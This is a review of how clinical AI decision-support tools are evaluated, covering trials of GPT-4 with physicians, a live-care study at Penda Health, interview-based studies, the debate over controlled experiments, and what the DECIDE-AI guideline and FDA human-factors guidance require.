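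*From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial of a workflow in which the clinician and a custom version of GPT each gave an opinion, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each point. The AI gave its opinion before the clinician in some sessions and afterwards in others. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians diagnosed radiology cases either without advice or with advice in one of several formats.

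| Participants and task | What they used | Result | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 physicians, diagnosis | GPT-4 and usual resources | 76%, against 74% with usual resources; adjusted difference 2 points (95% interval −4 to 8) | 92% |
| 92 physicians, management | GPT-4 | 6.5 points higher (2.7 to 10.2), about two minutes longer per case | |
| 70 clinicians, diagnosis | AI that compares its opinion with the clinician's | 85% with the AI first and 82% with the AI second, against 75% | 90% |
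| Radiology diagnosis | Plain answer | 5.0 points higher than without advice (−1.8 to 11.8) | |
| | List of possible diagnoses | 2.5 points higher (−4.0 to 9.0) | |
| | Step-by-step reasoning | About 12 points higher | |

How a tool presents its help seems to matter as much as the model behind it. In the radiology trial, only the step-by-step format produced a clear gain. In the 2024 trial, GPT-4 alone scored far higher than the physicians who could consult it, so they must have left much of its help unused. The trials used different cases and scoring, so the table is not evidence that the comparing AI was better than ordinary access to GPT-4. The models date from 2025 or earlier and current ones are much stronger, so the exact scores are out of date. However, physicians will benefit from a stronger model only if they use its advice.

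These trials used written cases, whereas *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports a study in live care at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. The tool checks a clinician's entries in the patient record at points such as diagnosis and treatment, and warns of possible errors. The researchers compared visits to clinicians with and without the tool, 39,849 visits in all, and independent physicians looked for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. All the clinicians with the tool who answered a survey said it had improved their care, which is consistent with the measured drop in errors. Penda had designed the tool with its own clinicians over several rounds. Several of the researchers work for Penda, so an independent study elsewhere would be valuable.

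Controlled studies in routine care are still rare in some fields. Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging*, reviewed 38 studies of AI that clinicians used on real scans. Only one was randomised. The reviewers rated one of the other 37 at low risk of bias, four at moderate risk, and the rest at serious or critical risk, so studying a tool in routine use does not by itself produce strong evidence. Most of the studies focused on the technology's performance and much less on the clinicians' experience.

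### What interviews explain

A trial can show that a tool made no difference without showing why. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians in their trial may have prompted GPT-4 badly, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not test any of these explanations. The remedy depends on which is right, since better training might fix bad prompting but would do little for a physician who rejects good advice. Interviews and recordings could have narrowed down the explanations. Rahdari and colleagues watched clinicians scan each answer for a point that confirmed their own view, which fits the last two explanations better than bad prompting.

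The AICare study shows how interviews can help explain the results of a controlled evaluation. Senior clinicians took about 18 seconds longer per case with AICare than without it, while the few junior ones were about 36 seconds faster. Screen recordings showed that the seniors inspected points on the risk curve more than three times as often. In the interviews, a chief physician described using AICare as "a process of verification and comparison", and another criticised its cluttered charts. A resident looked at the overall curve first to judge the patient's risk. The seniors' extra time may therefore have gone into checking the AI, which the developers would want to keep, or into deciphering the charts, which they would want to fix, and timing data alone could not distinguish the two.

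The difference that the interviews were used to explain may not be real. Neither change in time was statistically significant, and only three junior clinicians had usable recordings. The paper defines juniors as clinicians with five years' experience or less and reports accuracy for three juniors among the eight nephrology clinicians, but its list of participants shows only one in that group. People can nearly always find a reason for a result, so researchers should first ask whether the result is likely to be real and then treat the reason as something to test.

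Interviews also revealed a fault that was not visible in the averages. One chief physician noticed that the AI's summary had flagged digestive disease as a risk factor although its recorded value was zero. The physician said that doctors cannot trust a conclusion that contradicts clinical common sense, so the error is worth fixing even if it happened only once.

McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, combined the methods on a larger scale. Twenty physicians worked on 302 difficult published cases. For each case, two of them first listed possible diagnoses unaided. One was then randomly assigned to use internet search and other sources, and the other could also use a language model. Specialists who knew the full case judged the lists. The correct diagnosis was on 51.7% of the lists made with the model, 44.4% of those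 made with search alone, and 59.1% of those the model produced by itself.

The researchers then interviewed five of the physicians for 30 minutes each. The physicians said that the model widened their lists and sped up the work on difficult cases, and that its best use at the time was in education. Specialists who rated the lists also found them more comprehensive. The interviews were less suited to explaining why physicians with the model did worse than the model alone. The eight published questions cover when physicians trusted the model's output, but not why they left out a correct diagnosis it had suggested.

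Researchers can plan to choose interview topics from the evaluation results. After the last case, they look for moments when the clinician rejected a correct answer from the tool or followed a wrong one. They discuss these moments with the clinician, as in retrospective think-aloud, before revealing which answer was correct. They should also interview clinicians whom the tool did not help, because those who volunteer may be the ones who liked it.

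Interviews are also useful before a trial. The *CaseMaster* team interviewed six educators before building its tool and testing it with 12 students. In a pilot, McDuff and colleagues found that physicians asked the model about laboratory results and scans that were not in the case, and that it made up answers. They warned participants in the main study against such questions. Without the pilot, made-up answers could have distorted the results.

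### The dispute over experiments

Researchers disagree about whether complex tools need experiments. In 2008 Saul Greenberg and Bill Buxton, who study how people use computers, argued that usability evaluation can do harm when researchers apply it by rule rather than because it suits the question. In their view, testing an early idea can lead people to abandon it before anyone has worked out its uses, and a laboratory test provides little evidence of how people will adopt a technology over years. They also complained that many experiments only look for one situation in which the new design does better.

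Their argument is a good reason not to run a trial of a rough prototype, but it does not justify claiming that a tool is effective without a trial. Their complaint about experiments also applies to some controlled studies of AI tools, because developers usually choose the comparison themselves.

Zhang takes almost the opposite view, arguing that case studies and interviews cannot show that a system caused an improvement because they do not control the factors that could affect the outcome. For Zhang, experiments are the only reliable way to show this. Yet Zhang also considers the usual experiments a poor fit, because they come from research on actions that take up to about ten seconds, such as finding an icon, while analysing data takes minutes or hours and has no fixed path. Scores such as the SUS do not measure whether people reasoned better. As a compromise, Zhang proposes testing the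 core parts of a system separately. One team did this with its tool for analysing sports matches, running experiments on two of the tool's main subtasks.

The researchers Wu and colleagues interviewed for *In Defence of Visual Analytics Systems* gave practical reasons for the shortage of experiments. Many fields have no fair system to compare with, other teams' tools are often unavailable, and it is hard to choose tasks that suit two different systems. However, one researcher warned that favourable feedback "might be cherry-picked", and others suggested comparing a tool with an earlier prototype or with a version that lacks one component.

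The disagreement over controlled experiments is smaller than it looks, because the difficulty of running one depends mostly on whether the task has a right answer. Drug questions and diagnostic cases do, so the practical objections are weak for tools such as KNOWNET. DiagLink is at least as complex as KNOWNET, and its developers ran a controlled study with 12 physicians, for which they built a version that differed in one respect. The objections are stronger for a tool that helps people explore hospital data without a set question. Its developers could test whether people read each chart correctly, then log how they use the tool over several months.

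### What DECIDE-AI and the FDA ask for

The DECIDE-AI guideline, published in 2022 by an international group of experts, is meant for the stage before large trials. It lists what authors should report, including usability, how users' performance changed with practice, how often users agreed with the AI, why they departed from its advice, and what errors occurred. It does not set a standard that a tool has to pass.

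The FDA's human factors guidance applies to software that the agency regulates as a medical device, which excludes some decision support software. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026) explains the rules the agency has applied to new submissions since 1 August 2026. The information a manufacturer submits depends largely on whether the device has critical tasks, which are those that could seriously harm someone if a user did them wrongly or not at all. If a new device has none, the manufacturer describes the users, the interface and known problems, and explains why it is not submitting test data. If it has critical tasks, the FDA may expect a full report on human factors validation testing, particularly when the interface is complex or users of similar devices have made known errors.

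FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026) covers the testing itself. This August update does not fundamentally change what the agency expects, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026). The 2016 version recommended at least 15 participants from each major user group, who perform the critical tasks on the final design in realistic conditions. Interviewers then ask them about any errors and difficulties. Such a test normally has no comparison group, so it can show that people are able to use a tool safely, but not that they make better decisions with it.

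In one FDA example, a company changes how well its software detects lesions in the gut but leaves the screen unchanged. For human factors, the FDA expects only a conclusion and a short summary. That is reasonable for buttons and labels, but users may have learned when to doubt the old algorithm, so the team should check again how users rely on the software, even if the rules do not require it.

The table below gives the least evidence that each claim needs, and what the two guidelines ask for on the same point.

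| Claim | Least evidence | DECIDE-AI | FDA human factors guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool has this fault | One recorded session or logged output | Errors, with their rate, apparent cause and possible effect on patients | Known use problems, and the risks of each task |
| These are the main views of this profession | Interviews with independent members of the profession until few new themes appear | No specific request | Not enough to show safe use |
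| Intended users can operate it safely | Observed use of the final version on every critical task | Usability results and learning curves | Validation testing, if the critical tasks and risks call for it |
| Its answers are accurate | Blind scoring of a random sample of outputs against a reference standard | Errors in the AI's recommendations | Outside its scope |
| People rely on it appropriately | Records of what users did with enough right and wrong outputs | Agreement with the AI, and reasons for departing from its advice | Errors on critical tasks, which may include misreading an output |
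| It improves decisions or saves time | A randomised or counterbalanced comparison with current practice, with enough cases and blind scoring | Written for the stage before such trials | Outside its scope |
| It improves patients' health | A randomised comparison in live care that measures patients' outcomes | Written for the stage before such trials | Outside its scope |
| This is why it did or did not help | Recordings and interviews from the comparison, then a new test of the explanation | Reasons why users changed their minds | Interviews about the causes of use errors |
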